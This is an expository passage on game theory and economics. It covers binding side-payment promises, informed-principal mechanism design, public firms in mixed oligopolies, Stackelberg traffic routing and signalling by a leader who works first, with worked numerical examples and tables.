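In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the power to promise payments doesn't help the implementor. The other player can keep using the strategy that was safest for him without the promise, and the promise can only add to what that strategy brings him, so he gets at least as much as before. Because payments between the players leave the sum of their payoffs at zero, the implementor gets no more.

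In other games there is no limit to what she can gain. Suppose she runs a fishery that would earn 100 more if a factory upstream fitted a filter, which would cost the factory 1. She promises the factory slightly more than 1 for fitting it and keeps almost 99. Replacing 100 with a larger number raises her gain by the same amount.

Anderson and colleagues also show that a player may prefer a rival to hold the power. This happens in the prisoner's dilemma if the payoff for defecting against a cooperator is 8 instead of 9. The implementor would then keep 5 by defecting and paying the other player 3 to cooperate, but 6 by aiming for mutual cooperation, which now costs her only 1. She must also bind herself to cooperate, for instance by promising him 4 if she defects while he cooperates. She ends up with 6 and he with 8. Since the game is symmetric, each player would rather receive the promises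 than make them. Both would still rather hold the power than have nobody hold it, which would leave them with 3 each.

Total welfare can also fall without limit. Changing one number in the mayor's game is enough to produce an example:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 2, 100 | 4, 0 |
| Down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Without any promises, the players choose Up and Left, which gives the row player 2 and the column player 100. If the row player promises to pay the column player 2 whenever she plays Up, she will play Down and he will respond with Right. She then gets 3 and he gets 1, so she gains 1 and he loses 99. He would refuse the promise if he could, but the model doesn't include that option.

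In this example the 2 doesn't have to go to him. She could promise to burn it or give it to charity. In 1976 Hervé Moulin studied this kind of commitment, in which a player lowers some of her own payoffs before the game, and called it self-punishment. Self-punishment is enough when the only obstacle is the rule-maker's own temptation, as in both versions of the mayor's game. It doesn't help her in the prisoner's dilemma, because the other player defects whatever she does to her own payoffs. There she has to change his payoffs, so the money has to reach him.

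### When every player can make promises

The column player who lost 99 could have prevented this if he had also been able to make promises, since he would gladly have paid the row player a few units to keep playing Up. The harm in this example therefore seems to come from giving only one player that power, but giving it to everyone does not always make the outcome efficient. Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, find this when all the players can announce binding promises before the game, even though everyone knows all the payoffs and contracts cost nothing to write. Their examples include contributions to a public good, competition between firms and the use of a common resource.

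The prisoner's dilemma shows both possibilities. Take the version in which mutual cooperation pays each player 7 and defecting against a cooperator pays 9. Suppose each player promises to pay the other 2 for cooperating. A player who defects while the other cooperates now gets 9 − 2 = 7. Mutual cooperation still gives each player 7 because the two payments cancel out, so neither gains by defecting. Neither player can get more than 7 by announcing a different promise either, so mutual cooperation can last.

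If defecting against a cooperator yields 11, each player would have to promise the other 4. But a player who expects that promise can do better by defecting and offering the other just enough to cooperate anyway. She has to offer 3, so she keeps 8 instead of 7.

No other pair of promises solves this problem. Whatever one player promises for each outcome, the other can promise to hand back in that outcome, which leaves her where she would be if she alone could make promises. Each player can therefore secure almost 8, so a solution would have to give them almost 16 in total, but the game never produces more than 14.

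| Payoff for defecting against a cooperator | Only one player can promise | Both can promise |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | She gets 6, he gets 8 | 7 each is stable |
| 9 | She gets 6, he gets 3 | 7 each is stable |
| 11 | She gets 8, he gets 3 | No definite pair of promises is stable |

The order of the offers matters too. *Alternate contracts for side payments* models two players who take turns making offers, and finds more efficiency, of a certain type, than when they make their promises simultaneously. Like Jackson and Wilkie's result, this depends on courts or another authority that can observe how the game was played and enforce payment.

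### A rule-maker with a secret

All these players know one another's payoffs, but a rule-maker often knows something the others don't, such as the quality of the goods she sells or how badly she needs a deal. Economists call such a rule-maker an *informed principal* and the other players agents.

The rule-maker's choice of rule may reveal what she knows. For example, a buyer may pay more for a product with a warranty partly because he values the warranty and partly because he takes it as a sign of quality. *Neo-Optimum* (Mylovanov and Tröger, 2025) explains that the standard method of mechanism design then fails. That method takes agents' beliefs as given and looks for the best rule that gives agents a reason to be honest, but here their beliefs depend on which rule she proposes.

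In *Mechanism Design by an Informed Principal*, Myerson (1983) describes a dilemma for a rule-maker who has private information. To conceal this information, she must choose the same mechanism whatever she knows, but what she knows may affect which mechanism she prefers.

Myerson's solution is the *inscrutability principle*. Suppose a seller's cost is either 0 or 0.4, and a buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A seller with no costs would post a price of 0.5, and one with a cost of 0.4 would post 0.7. Instead, both types can propose the same mechanism, in which the seller reports her cost and the price is set at 0.5 or 0.7 accordingly. She has no reason to lie, since each type gets the price she would have chosen. The buyer learns nothing about her cost from the proposal, because both types make it.

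The same construction works for any set of proposals. If different types of rule-maker would propose different mechanisms, every type can instead propose a single mechanism that contains them all and lets the rule-maker choose among them by her report. The agents would have accepted each mechanism knowing what its proposal revealed about her type, so they will also accept the combined one without knowing which part will apply. She therefore loses nothing by restricting herself to rules that every type would propose. Keeping her type secret this way requires her to take part, because her report is now a move in the game.

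The larger mechanism may also let her offer terms that the separate ones could not, because agents who don't know which part of it will apply need to find the terms acceptable only on average. She can include terms that an agent would refuse if he knew her type, as long as he expects to do well enough under the terms for her other types.

### Why hiding a cost changes nothing

In the two-price example, this extra freedom is worthless. A buyer who values the good at 0.6 accepts a price of 0.5 and refuses 0.7, whatever the seller's cost. Maskin and Tirole (1990), in *The Principal-Agent Relationship with an Informed Principal*, studied when such freedom does have value. They assumed *private values*, meaning the principal's secret affects what she wants but not what any outcome is worth to the agents.

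Maskin and Tirole treat the principal's possible types as traders in an imaginary market for slack in the conditions that a mechanism has to meet. One type can break a condition slightly if another type more than meets it, because the agent cares only about the average across types. Both types gain from trading if they value the different kinds of slack at different rates.

A case with two kinds of buyer shows why these rates are often equal. Suppose half of a seller's buyers have high values and half have low ones. Her contract has to make low-value buyers willing to take part and stop high-value buyers from pretending to have low values. If she could break the first condition by 1, she could charge every buyer 1 more, including high-value buyers, because pretending would cost them 1 more too. If she could break the second by 1, she could charge only the high-value buyers 1 more, for an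 average gain of 1/2 per buyer.

The numbers 1 and 1/2 are the same whether the seller's cost is 0 or 0.4. The two types therefore have nothing to trade, and the seller does equally well whether or not the buyer knows her cost. This argument relies on *quasi-linear* payoffs, where a payment of 1 is worth 1 to each player however much they already have. If the players dislike risk, an extra payment is worth more to a type that would otherwise do badly. The numbers can then differ between types, and the seller can gain by hiding her cost.

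For many years, every case with money and private values that economists worked out fitted this pattern. *Optimal Auction Design and Irrelevance of Privacy of Information* (Mylovanov and Tröger, 2008) gave a simple condition that covers many of these cases, including Myerson's auctions when only the seller knows her cost.

### Half shares in one business

Mylovanov and Tröger (2013), in *Mechanism Design by an Informed Principal*, found that quasi-linear payoffs alone do not guarantee the result, which also depends on what happens if the agent refuses the deal.

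Suppose two partners each own half of a business. Each privately knows what the whole business is worth to them, a value equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Half the business is worth half as much to them. One partner, the principal, proposes a contract. If the other refuses, each keeps their half.

If he knows that her value is v, her best contract is a pair of posted prices. She offers to buy his half at a price based on v/2 for the whole business, or to sell him her half at a price based on (1 + v)/2 for the whole. If v is 0.4, she offers to buy at a rate of 0.2 and sell at 0.7, and they don't trade if his value is in between. Averaged over all her possible values, she gains 1/12, or about 0.083.

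If he doesn't know her value, she can do better with a contract in three stages:

1. He pays her a fee of 1/4 and provisionally receives the whole business.
2. She may take the whole business for a price of 1/2. She does this if her value is above 1/2.
3. If he still holds the business, she offers to buy it for v/2. If she holds it, she offers to sell it to him for (1 + v)/2.

These figures come from applying Mylovanov and Tröger's general solution to this case. The price of 1/2 makes a principal with a value of 1/2 indifferent between taking the business and leaving it with her partner. The fee of 1/4 is the most she can charge without losing any partners with middling values.

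Consider a partner whose value is 0.3, so that his half is worth 0.15 to him. If her value is low, he pays 0.25 for a second half that is worth only 0.15, and loses 0.1. If her value is high, he gives up his half, receives 0.5 and has paid 0.25, so he gains 0.1. The positions are reversed for a partner with a value of 0.7:

| His value | His gain if her value is below 1/2 | His gain if it is above 1/2 | Average |
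|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |

Both partners accept only because they don't know her value. If they knew it was low, the partner with a value of 0.3 would refuse, and if they knew it was high, the other would.

Principals with low and high values can make the trade in slack that wasn't possible for the seller, because each has slack with the partners the other finds hard to satisfy. When a seller owns the whole good, the buyers with the lowest values are always the hardest to attract, whatever her cost. When the partners own half each, who is hardest to attract depends on the principal's own value. A principal with a low value mostly wants to sell, so she finds it hard to satisfy partners with low values, who don't want to buy. One with a high value mostly wants to buy, so she finds it hard to satisfy partners with high values, who don't want to sell.

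The contract gives her the following gains:

| Her value | Her gain if he knows it | Her gain if she hides it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0.125 | 0.250 |
| 0.25 or 0.75 | 0.078 | 0.141 |
| 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.063 |

The principal's average gain rises by 75%, from 1/12 to 7/48. Mylovanov and Tröger point out that a principal who is barred from playing in her own mechanism can do no better than if everyone knew her type. The whole increase in this example therefore comes from taking part. She makes the second-stage decision, and the contract works because the agent can't predict it.

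Mylovanov and Tröger prove that a principal gains in this way whenever both partners own part of the good. If one partner owns all of it, posted prices are best and she gains nothing by keeping her secret. They suggest other applications, such as a firm and a union renegotiating a labour contract, where the existing contract takes the place of the half shares.

They also prove that the principal's types can agree on such a contract. Once she knows her value, she would like terms that favour it, but proposing them could reveal it. Yet in every setting with money and independent private values that they consider, an informed principal can get the contract she would have chosen before learning her type, so she has no reason to sign one before then.

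Half of this increase comes from the other partner, whose average gain falls from 1/24 to 1/96 when he doesn't know her value. Their combined gain still rises, from 0.125 to 0.156, because the business always ends up with a single owner, usually the partner who values it more. But if she values it at 0.4 and he values it at 0.3, for example, she offers him 0.2 in the last stage and he keeps the business.

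*How Informed Do You Want Your Principal to Be?* finds that banning sellers from using private information at all can make buyers worse off, although some restrictions are usually worthwhile. For example, suppose a seller posts prices to ten buyers, six of whom value a good at 2 and four at 1. If she can't tell them apart, she charges 2, because that earns her 12 and a price of 1 earns 10. No buyer gains anything. If she can recognise three of the high-value buyers, she charges those three 2 and the other seven 1, because a price of 1 earns 7 from the seven and a price of 2 earns 6. The four low-value buyers then get the good, and the three high-value buyers she didn't recognise save 1 each.

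### Secrets that matter to the other side

In a second kind of problem, the rule-maker's secret directly affects what the deal is worth to the others. Economists call this *common values*, and Maskin and Tirole analysed it in a 1992 paper. In *Neo-Optimum*, Mylovanov and Tröger give the example of a worker who proposes her own employment contract.

Suppose the worker produces either 1 or 2, and only she knows which. A contract specifies a wage w and a task level e. The task produces nothing for the employer and reduces the worker's payoff by e divided by her productivity, so a given level is easier for the more productive type. The employer's profit is what the worker produces minus her wage.

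If the employer knew that a worker produced 2, she could ask for a wage of 2 and no task. Since he doesn't know, a worker who produces 1 would ask for the same. The more productive worker can distinguish herself by offering to do a task of 1 for a wage of 2, which gives her 2 − 1/2 = 1.5. A less productive worker who copied her would get 2 − 1 = 1, the same as from a wage of 1 without a task, so she has no reason to. The more productive worker gets 0.5 less than she would if the employer knew her productivity, because she has to do the task to prove it.

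Alternatively, both types can ask for the same wage and no task. If b is the probability that the worker produces 2, the employer will pay at most 1 + b on average.

| Probability of the productive type | Common wage, for both types | Productive type's payoff from separating |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| 1/2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3/4 | 1.75 | 1.5 |

The productive worker does better to reveal her type if it is rare and to hide it if it is common. The less productive worker always prefers to hide hers.

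Separation also guarantees each type a minimum payoff. A worker of either type can propose a contract containing both options, a wage of 1 with no task and a wage of 2 with a task of 1, and choose between them later. The employer breaks even on each option if the intended type chooses it, so he can accept the contract whatever he believes about her. Therefore, no equilibrium can give the productive type less than 1.5 or the other type less than 1.

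### How to take an unexpected proposal

These minimum payoffs don't determine the outcome. Suppose the worker is productive with probability 3/4 and the employer expects her to propose the contract with the two options. A worker of either type would do better with a common wage of 1.75. But if she proposes it, the employer may conclude that only an unproductive worker would avoid the task, and refuse. She expects this and doesn't propose it, so the contract with the two options remains an equilibrium.

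This result is strange because the rule-maker chooses the rules. In 1983 Myerson proposed a solution called the *neutral optimum*. No other mechanism is better for every type of principal, where her type is what she privately knows, and the solution also balances the interests of the different types. Myerson proved that a neutral optimum exists under broad conditions, but it is so hard to compute that most later authors used other solutions designed for particular classes of problems.

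*Neo-Optimum* offers a solution that is easier to use. It takes Joseph Farrell's test, which Baliga and colleagues used to decide when a planner should believe an objection, and applies it to the principal's proposals. When she proposes something unexpected, the agents should rule out any of her types that would lose from it and keep the relative odds of those that would gain.

In the worker's case, both types gain from the common wage of 1.75, so the employer has no reason to change his estimate that the worker is productive with probability 3/4. At that estimate he breaks even and can accept, so the contract with two options fails the test. If the probability is 1/4 instead, the two-option contract passes. A common wage of 1.25 then fails because the productive worker could gain by separating.

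In some games no attainable result passes Farrell's test. Mylovanov and Tröger therefore accept any attainable result that gives every type of principal at least as much as the limit of a sequence of payoffs that pass, whether or not those payoffs are attainable. Such a solution exists in every problem that Myerson's theory covers, because every neutral optimum is one.

Mylovanov and Tröger (2026), in *Neutral Optimum in Private-Values Settings*, used this result to answer a question open since 1990: how Myerson's solution relates to Maskin and Tirole's solution for private values. They prove that every neutral optimum also satisfies the extended version of Maskin and Tirole's conditions. The proof relies on agents with private values caring only about the average of what the principal's types will do. If some types would gain from a different proposal, one can move parts of the terms, along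 with the matching probabilities, from one type to another without changing that average. The proof repeats this step until the proposal passes Farrell's test.

Therefore, with money and private values, any neutral optimum is also a contract the principal would have chosen before learning her type. For example, if the two partners' business could have only finitely many values, Myerson's solution would give the principal the highest average gain of any acceptable contract.

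## When a public authority does better by acting inside the game

A principal who hides her type inside a contract plays to keep more for herself. A public authority that wants a good result for everyone may play because it lacks the power to impose the rule it needs, as authorities often do. With that power, it would seem to have less reason to play, since it could choose good rules and stay out. A government may be unable to control a price or charge for road use, for example, but own one of the firms in the industry or some of the vehicles on the road. It can then influence the other players through its own moves.

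### A public firm that makes up the shortfall

Economists call a market in which a state-owned firm competes with a few private ones a *mixed oligopoly*. In the standard model, the private firms maximise profit and the public firm maximises total surplus, the value of the output to buyers minus the cost of producing it. This objective distinguishes the public firm from, for example, a private platform that sells in its own market.

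Suppose two firms sell at a price of 12 − Q, where Q is their combined output, and a firm that makes q units has costs of q²/2. Its marginal cost, the cost of a little more output, is then q. If both firms are private and choose output at the same time, each makes 3 units, the price is 6, and total surplus is 45. Total surplus would reach its maximum of 48 if each made 4 units, because the price would then be 4, equal to marginal cost. The firms produce less than this because each knows that cutting its output raises the price of everything it sells.

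Harris and Wiens (1980), in *Government Enterprise*, suppose that the government owns one of the firms and can announce a response rule for it. The government works out the best total output Q\* and promises to make up whatever the private firms leave unproduced:

q₀ = Q\* − (q₁ + … + qₙ).

In the example Q\* is 8, so if the private firm cuts its output from 4 to 3, the public firm raises its own from 4 to 5 and the price stays at 4. At that price, the private firm's profit from making q units is 4q − q²/2, which is 8 for 4 units and 7.5 for 3. Since the private firm can't move the price, it does best to produce until its marginal cost equals the price, as a small firm in a competitive market would. This is a dominant strategy because the price stays the same whatever other private firms do.

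Under this rule the government decides only the industry's total output. The private firms' pursuit of profit determines how production is divided among them, and a firm with lower costs will produce more without anyone ordering it to.

Harris and Wiens get a weaker result when the firms sell similar but not identical products. A rule can still make the efficient outputs an equilibrium, but each private firm's best output now depends on what the others make, and several firms might gain by departing from the equilibrium together. Their analysis also concerns the long run, and for a while after announcing the rule, a public firm may lack the capacity to make up a large shortfall.

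### Finding the right output by trial and error

Harris and Wiens describe a way for the government to find Q\* without asking the private firms for their costs, which it may not know. The public firm announces a target for total output, makes up any shortfall in the private firms' output, and compares its own marginal cost with the price. If its marginal cost is lower, it raises the target for the next round, and if it is higher, it lowers the target.

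With a target of 7, for example, the price is 5, the private firm makes 5 units, and the public firm makes 2. The public firm could produce more at a marginal cost of 2 and sell at nearly 5, so it raises the target. With a target of 9, the price is 3, the private firm makes 3 units, and the public firm has to make 6 at a marginal cost of 6, so it lowers the target. Harris and Wiens prove that if the public firm adjusts gradually and the private firms respond honestly, total surplus rises until it reaches its maximum.

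A private firm that understands the procedure has a reason to respond dishonestly, as the household did when it misled the electricity planner. Suppose it makes only 3 units whatever the target. At a target of 8, the public firm has to make 5 units, and its marginal cost is above the price of 4, so it lowers the target. The process stops at a target of 7.5, where the public firm makes 4.5 units and the price is 4.5. The private firm earns 9 instead of 8, which is the most it can get by holding its output steady. Total surplus falls to 47.25, but most of the gain over two private firms remains. Harris and Wiens say that how far firms would go in practice depends on how farsighted they are and how well they understand the public firm's procedure.

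### When the public firm should seek profit

The shortfall rule works only if the private firms believe the public firm's promise. *Alternative Strategies of a Public Enterprise in Oligopoly* (De Fraja and Delbono, 1989) compares four simpler arrangements. In the first, the public firm commits to a fixed output before the private firms choose theirs. In the second and third, it chooses at the same time as they do, aiming at total surplus in the second and profit in the third. In the fourth, the government owns the whole industry.

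The table shows total surplus under these arrangements, as a percentage of the maximum, for a version of the example with more private rivals and the same costs for every firm. Full state ownership and the shortfall rule would both score 100 in every row.

| Private rivals | Public firm commits to an output first | Same time, aims at total surplus | Same time, aims at profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.4 | 96.0 | 93.8 |
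| 2 | 97.0 | 96.3 | 96.0 |
| 3 | 97.7 | 96.9 | 97.2 |
| 5 | 98.6 | 97.9 | 98.4 |
| 10 | 99.4 | 99.1 | 99.4 |

Like the leader in Stackelberg's duopoly, the public firm does better by going first. If it can't, then once it has three or more rivals in this example, total surplus is higher when it seeks profit than when it tries to maximize total surplus. De Fraja and Delbono prove that the same holds in their model whenever there are enough private firms.

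A public firm that aims to maximize total surplus produces too large a share of the industry's output. Suppose it has three rivals, the price is 14 − Q, where Q is total output, and each firm's marginal cost equals its own output. The public firm makes 4 units and its rivals make 2 each, so the price is 4. Buyers value another unit at 4, which is also the public firm's marginal cost, so it has no reason to make less. But its rivals could have made its last unit for about 2. If it seeks profit instead, all four firms make 2⅓ units. Total output falls from 10 to 9⅓, but the industry saves more by sharing production equally than the lost output was worth to buyers. With many rivals the lost output is small, because they replace most of what the public firm stops making.

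Poyago-Theotoky (2024), in *Mixed Oligopoly and Public Enterprises*, reviews later work in which the public firm gives some weight to both profit and total surplus. Toshihiro Matsumura showed in 1998 that a government should generally keep some but not all of its shares in such a firm, assuming that the firm gives more weight to total surplus as the state's stake rises. In the example with n private rivals, the best weight on profit is n/(n + 4), or 1/5 with one rival and 3/7 with three. A firm with this mixed goal, choosing at the same time as its rivals, produces exactly what it would have committed to by moving first. Its rivals respond to its goal as they would have responded to its commitment, so selling some of the shares can replace the power to move first. This result assumes a fixed number of firms. Matsumura and a co-author later found that if domestic firms can enter freely, the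 public firm should aim purely at total surplus.

So far every firm has had the same costs, and marginal cost has risen with output. If marginal cost were constant and the same for all, a public firm aiming at total surplus would push the price down to cost and leave the private firms nothing to gain by producing. Poyago-Theotoky therefore also considers a public firm whose constant unit cost is c, with one private rival that produces for nothing. If the price is 12 − Q, the public firm makes 12 − 2c units, the private firm makes c, and the price is c. Without a public firm the private one would be a monopolist, making 6 units, and total surplus would be 54. With the public firm, total surplus is

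72 − 12c + 1.5c²,

which is above 54 only if c is less than 2. Between 2 and 6, the public firm lowers the price and still does harm, because it makes units at a cost of c that its rival could have made for nothing. Whether real public firms have higher costs than private ones is disputed, and Poyago-Theotoky finds studies pointing in both directions.

### Participation or regulation from outside

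A government that knows enough can get the efficient result by regulating prices, without owning a firm. In the example with two firms, a legal price of 4 would lead two private firms to make 4 units each, together exactly meeting demand at that price. Harris and Wiens accept this and base their case for the public firm on what the regulator doesn't know. A public firm knows its own costs, and can infer something about its rivals' costs from them if they use similar technology. A regulator has to pay for this information or get it from firms that may distort it.

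The two kinds of mistake also have different effects. Suppose the regulator sets the price at 3. Buyers want 9 units, but two private firms will make only 6, so somebody has to ration the supply. If a public firm makes the equivalent mistake and announces a target of 9, the private firm makes 3 units and the public firm makes the other 6. Everybody willing to pay 3 gets the good, but the public firm makes its last units at a cost of up to 6. Total surplus is 45 in both cases if the regulator's rationing gives the scarce units to the buyers who value them most. Otherwise, the public firm's mistake does less harm.

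The economist Murat Sertel coined the term *regulation by participation* in 1986 for using a public firm that produces alongside private ones. *Comparing the performance of a cournot oligopoly under different forms of regulation* compares it with pretend-but-perform, a mechanism designed by Sertel and Semih Koray in which firms may misstate their costs but must then perform as if the statement were true.

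Neither a public firm nor an outside mechanism is always better in an established industry that has already paid its set-up costs. Which is better depends on the number of firms, the size of the set-up costs and how much more efficient the private firms are than the public one. But if the government chooses before the industry opens and firms can enter freely, the outside mechanism does better, however many private firms there are. The case for a public firm is therefore strongest in an established industry with a few large firms.

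### Steering traffic with part of the traffic

Drivers who each take the quickest road can slow one another down. In an example that goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, very many drivers travel between two towns on either a wide road or a narrow one. The wide road always takes 1 hour. The narrow road takes x hours if a fraction x of the drivers use it. The narrow road never takes longer than the wide one, so everybody uses it, and everybody takes an hour. If half of the drivers used the wide road instead, they would still take an hour, but the other half would take half an hour, so the average would be 3/4 of an hour.

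Suppose an authority can neither charge for the narrow road nor close it, but it controls a share α of the vehicles, where α is at most 1/2. It sends them all along the wide road. The other drivers still prefer the narrow road, which now takes 1 − α hours, so the average time is

α + (1 − α)².

If the authority controls a quarter of the traffic, it can cut the average travel time from 1 hour to 0.8125 hours, and with half the traffic it can reach the optimum of 0.75 hours. Its own vehicles still take an hour, so only the drivers it doesn't control benefit.

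Bonifaci, Harks and Schäfer (2010), in *Stackelberg Routing in Arbitrary Networks*, call this Stackelberg routing because the authority places its traffic first and the others respond. Their example is an Internet service provider that centrally routes some of the traffic crossing its network.

The authority changes the traffic only if it puts more vehicles on some route than selfish drivers would have put there. Kaporis, Politopoulou and Spirakis (2005), in *The price of Optimum in Stackelberg games*, prove this for parallel links, which are separate routes between the same two points, when each link slows down as its traffic increases. If the authority doesn't exceed the selfish level on any link, the other drivers make up the difference and every link carries the load it would have had anyway. An authority that sent its quarter of the vehicles along the narrow road would therefore leave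 the traffic unchanged.

An authority may need to control only a small share of the vehicles. If the narrow road takes x¹⁰⁰ hours, it's almost instant until nearly everyone uses it, and then it jams. Selfish drivers still all take it and spend an hour. The best arrangement puts about 4.5% of drivers on the wide road, which cuts the average time to 0.055 hours. An authority that controls one vehicle in twenty can bring this about.

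Tim Roughgarden introduced this form of the problem and proved guarantees for parallel links under a strategy called *largest latency first*. The authority computes the optimal loads, then fills links to those loads in order, starting with the link that has the longest delay at the optimum, until it runs out of vehicles. The average time is then at most 1/α times the optimum, however steeply delays rise. An authority with a tenth of the traffic (α = 0.1) therefore keeps the average time within ten times the optimum, whereas without any control the ratio has no upper limit. If delays rise in a straight line, the ratio is at most 4/(3 + α), compared with 4/3 without control. Both guarantees are for the worst case, and the actual ratio can be lower. In the two-road network with a quarter of the traffic, the second bound is 1.23 and the actual ratio is 1.08.

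This strategy is simple but not always the best. Roughgarden also proved that finding the best strategy is NP-hard, even for parallel links with linear delays, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Other researchers have found methods that get arbitrarily close to the best strategy on parallel links.

### How much control the optimum requires

Finding the smallest share of traffic an authority must control to enforce the optimum is easier than finding its best strategy with a given share. For parallel links, Kaporis and colleagues solve this problem with an algorithm that compares the selfish load on each link with the optimal one. If selfish drivers would underuse a link, the authority supplies the whole optimal load itself, and no one else will then want to use that link. The algorithm removes these links, calculates how selfish drivers would divide the remaining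 traffic over the rest, and repeats the comparison until the selfish loads are the optimal ones.

In the paper's example, five machines process jobs with a total load of 1. Each machine's delay is 1 divided by its spare capacity, a standard formula for queues.

| Machine | Capacity | Optimal load | Selfish load, all five machines | Selfish load, machines 1 and 5 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.402 | 0.452 | 0.42 |
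| 2 | 0.24 | 0.115 | 0.092 | – |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.160 | 0.152 | – |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.086 | 0.052 | – |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.238 | 0.252 | 0.22 |

In the first round, machines 2, 3 and 4 get too little traffic, so the authority fills them, using 36% of the load. Machine 5 had too much traffic at first, but once the authority has taken over the slower machines, selfish users send it too little, so the authority has to fill it too. The remaining users can only go to machine 1. The authority therefore needs to control 59.8% of the load in total.

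By controlling three-fifths of the load in this system, the authority cuts the average delay by only 7%, from about 6.76 with selfish users to the optimum of 6.30. On the narrow road that suddenly jams, it needed to control only a twentieth of the traffic to cut the delay by 95%. The benefit of controlling a given share of the traffic depends on how steeply delays rise where selfish users crowd together.

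### Networks in which no share is enough

Answering a question posed by Roughgarden, Bonifaci and colleagues proved that guarantees like these don't hold in every network. For any share below 100% that the authority controls, there are networks where even its best strategy leaves the average time arbitrarily many times the optimum.

The main construction is a chain of k bridges, all of which long-distance drivers have to cross. Each bridge also has a group of local drivers, who can take their own road, which takes 1 hour, or make a detour over the bridge. Crossing a bridge takes no time if only the long-distance drivers use it, and up to 1 hour if local drivers use it too, reaching the full hour when all of them do. The bridge never takes local drivers longer than their own road, so they choose it. This saves them little or no time and delays the long-distance drivers at every bridge.

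Suppose the authority controls half of all traffic. In the construction, a quarter of all drivers are then long-distance and three-quarters are local. If all local drivers kept to their own roads, the average time would be 3/4 hour. But by controlling half of all traffic, the authority can keep at most two-thirds of the local drivers off the bridges. The rest cause an average delay of 1/3 hour per bridge. With k bridges, a long-distance driver needs k/3 hours, which adds k/12 hours to the average over all traffic. With 90 bridges that is 7.5 hours, ten times the optimum, and the ratio grows with more bridges.

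Controlling the long-distance drivers wouldn't help, because they have only one route. The authority has to control the drivers who cause the delay, and they are spread over too many places. Bonifaci and colleagues show that the same thing can happen even if all traffic has the same start and destination, so separate groups of drivers are not the only cause.

The failure requires large networks. For a network of a given size, Bonifaci and colleagues prove that filling the slowest routes first keeps the ratio below some limit, though the limit grows with the number of junctions and links. They also show that an authority controlling a share α of the traffic can keep the total time spent by all traffic no higher than the optimum for 1 + √(1 − α) times as much traffic. This factor is 2 with no control and 1.5 with control of three-quarters of the traffic. For machines with the queueing delays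 of the last example, multiplying capacity by the same factor would make up for incomplete control. A network operator can therefore compare the cost of controlling more traffic with the cost of adding capacity.

Simple strategies can also do well if delays don't rise too steeply. One is to split the authority's vehicles among the routes in the same proportions as the optimal traffic pattern. In the two-road network, an authority with a quarter of the traffic would put half its vehicles on each road and get an average time of 0.89, compared with 0.81 from its best strategy. When delays rise in a straight line or flatten out as traffic grows, this proportional strategy never does more than 12% worse than the best one in any network.

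Tolls are not subject to the limit that Bonifaci and colleagues found. If the narrow road has a toll worth half an hour of a driver's time, half the drivers choose the wide road, because the narrow road then takes half an hour and the toll is worth another half hour. In any network, selfish routing gives the optimum if each driver pays for the delay he causes others. Later work found suitable tolls even for drivers who value their time differently. On the chain of bridges, a toll worth slightly more than an hour at each bridge keeps every local driver on his own road.

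Tolls distribute the gains differently. On the two roads, each driver's travel time plus toll still comes to 1, so nobody is better off until the authority returns the 1/4 it collects. When it controls half the vehicles instead, the other drivers save half an hour each and nobody pays anything. On the chain, long-distance drivers with no other route would pay 90 tolls. Kaporis and colleagues point out that controlling some of the traffic may also be easier to implement in a large network, because it needs no extra equipment or exchange of information with users.

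### A leader who works first

A third kind of authority knows something that the other players don't, but has no rule to announce and no large share of the total activity. Hermalin (1998), in *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership*, distinguishes leadership from authority because people follow a leader voluntarily. He asks how a leader can get rational people to follow her when she has a reason to mislead them.

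In a simple example, two people work on a project, and each unit of effort by either of them adds m to each person's payoff. The project is poor (m = 1) or good (m = 2) with equal probability. An effort of e also lowers the payoff of the person who makes it by e²/2. If both know m, each chooses an effort of m, because any further effort would take more from their own payoff than it adds. But each unit adds 2m to the team's total payoff, which would be highest if each chose 2m. Both therefore do too little even when they know what the project is worth.

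Now suppose that only the leader knows m. If she simply told the follower its value, she would always call the project good. Even when the project is poor, if he believed her, he would raise his effort from 1 to 2 and she would gain 1. He therefore has no reason to believe her.

She can persuade him that the project is good by working first where he can see it. If the project is poor and she admits it, both choose an effort of 1 and she gets 1.5. If she instead chooses an effort of e to make it look good, and he responds with an effort of 2, she gets e + 2 − e²/2. This is more than 1.5 only if e is below 1 + √2, or about 2.41. An effort of 2.41 is therefore convincing, because a leader with a poor project would gain nothing by copying it. It is worthwhile for a leader with a good project, who gets 5.91, compared with 4 if she chose an effort of 2 and the follower thought the project was poor.

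The table compares the arrangements. The last three columns give the combined payoff of the team.

| Arrangement | Leader's effort, good project | Follower's effort, good project | Good project | Poor project | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the leader knows, both choose at once | 2 | 1.5 | 10.88 | 3.38 | 7.13 |
| Both know | 2 | 2 | 12 | 3 | 7.5 |
| Only the leader knows, and she works first | 2.41 | 2 | 12.74 | 3 | 7.87 |
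| Best possible | 4 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 10 |

The team does better when the leader has a secret she must prove than when there is no secret. In most models of this kind, the effort a person makes to prove something is wasted, as with the task the productive worker took on to show her type. Here the extra effort is useful because everyone was working too little. The leader would prefer the follower to know the truth, because she would then get 6 instead of 5.91. But the follower gains more from the secret than the leader loses, getting 6.83 instead of 6.

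The argument assumes that one person's effort doesn't reduce the value of another's. If it does, as when a charity needs only a certain sum, someone who goes first can give little and leave the rest to others. Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2007), in *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games*, note that contributions will then often be smaller when people give in turn rather than all at once.

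### The example in the laboratory

Potters and colleagues tested whether people follow a leader because of what they learn from her action. They paired a leader with a follower, and each chose between two options. Option A paid 40 pence to the person who chose it. Option B paid both members of the pair the same amount, which was equally likely to be 0, 30 or 60 pence. When B paid 30 pence, choosing it cost a player 10 pence but gave the pair 20 pence more in total than choosing A.

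In two of the four versions of the experiment, both players knew the value of B, and in the other two only the leader did. In one version of each pair, the follower saw the leader's choice before making his own. The table shows who should choose B if both players care only about their own money.

| Value of B to each player | Both know it, in either order | Only the leader knows, follower can't see her choice | Only the leader knows, follower sees her choice | Best for the pair |
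|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| 30 | Neither | Neither | Both | Both |
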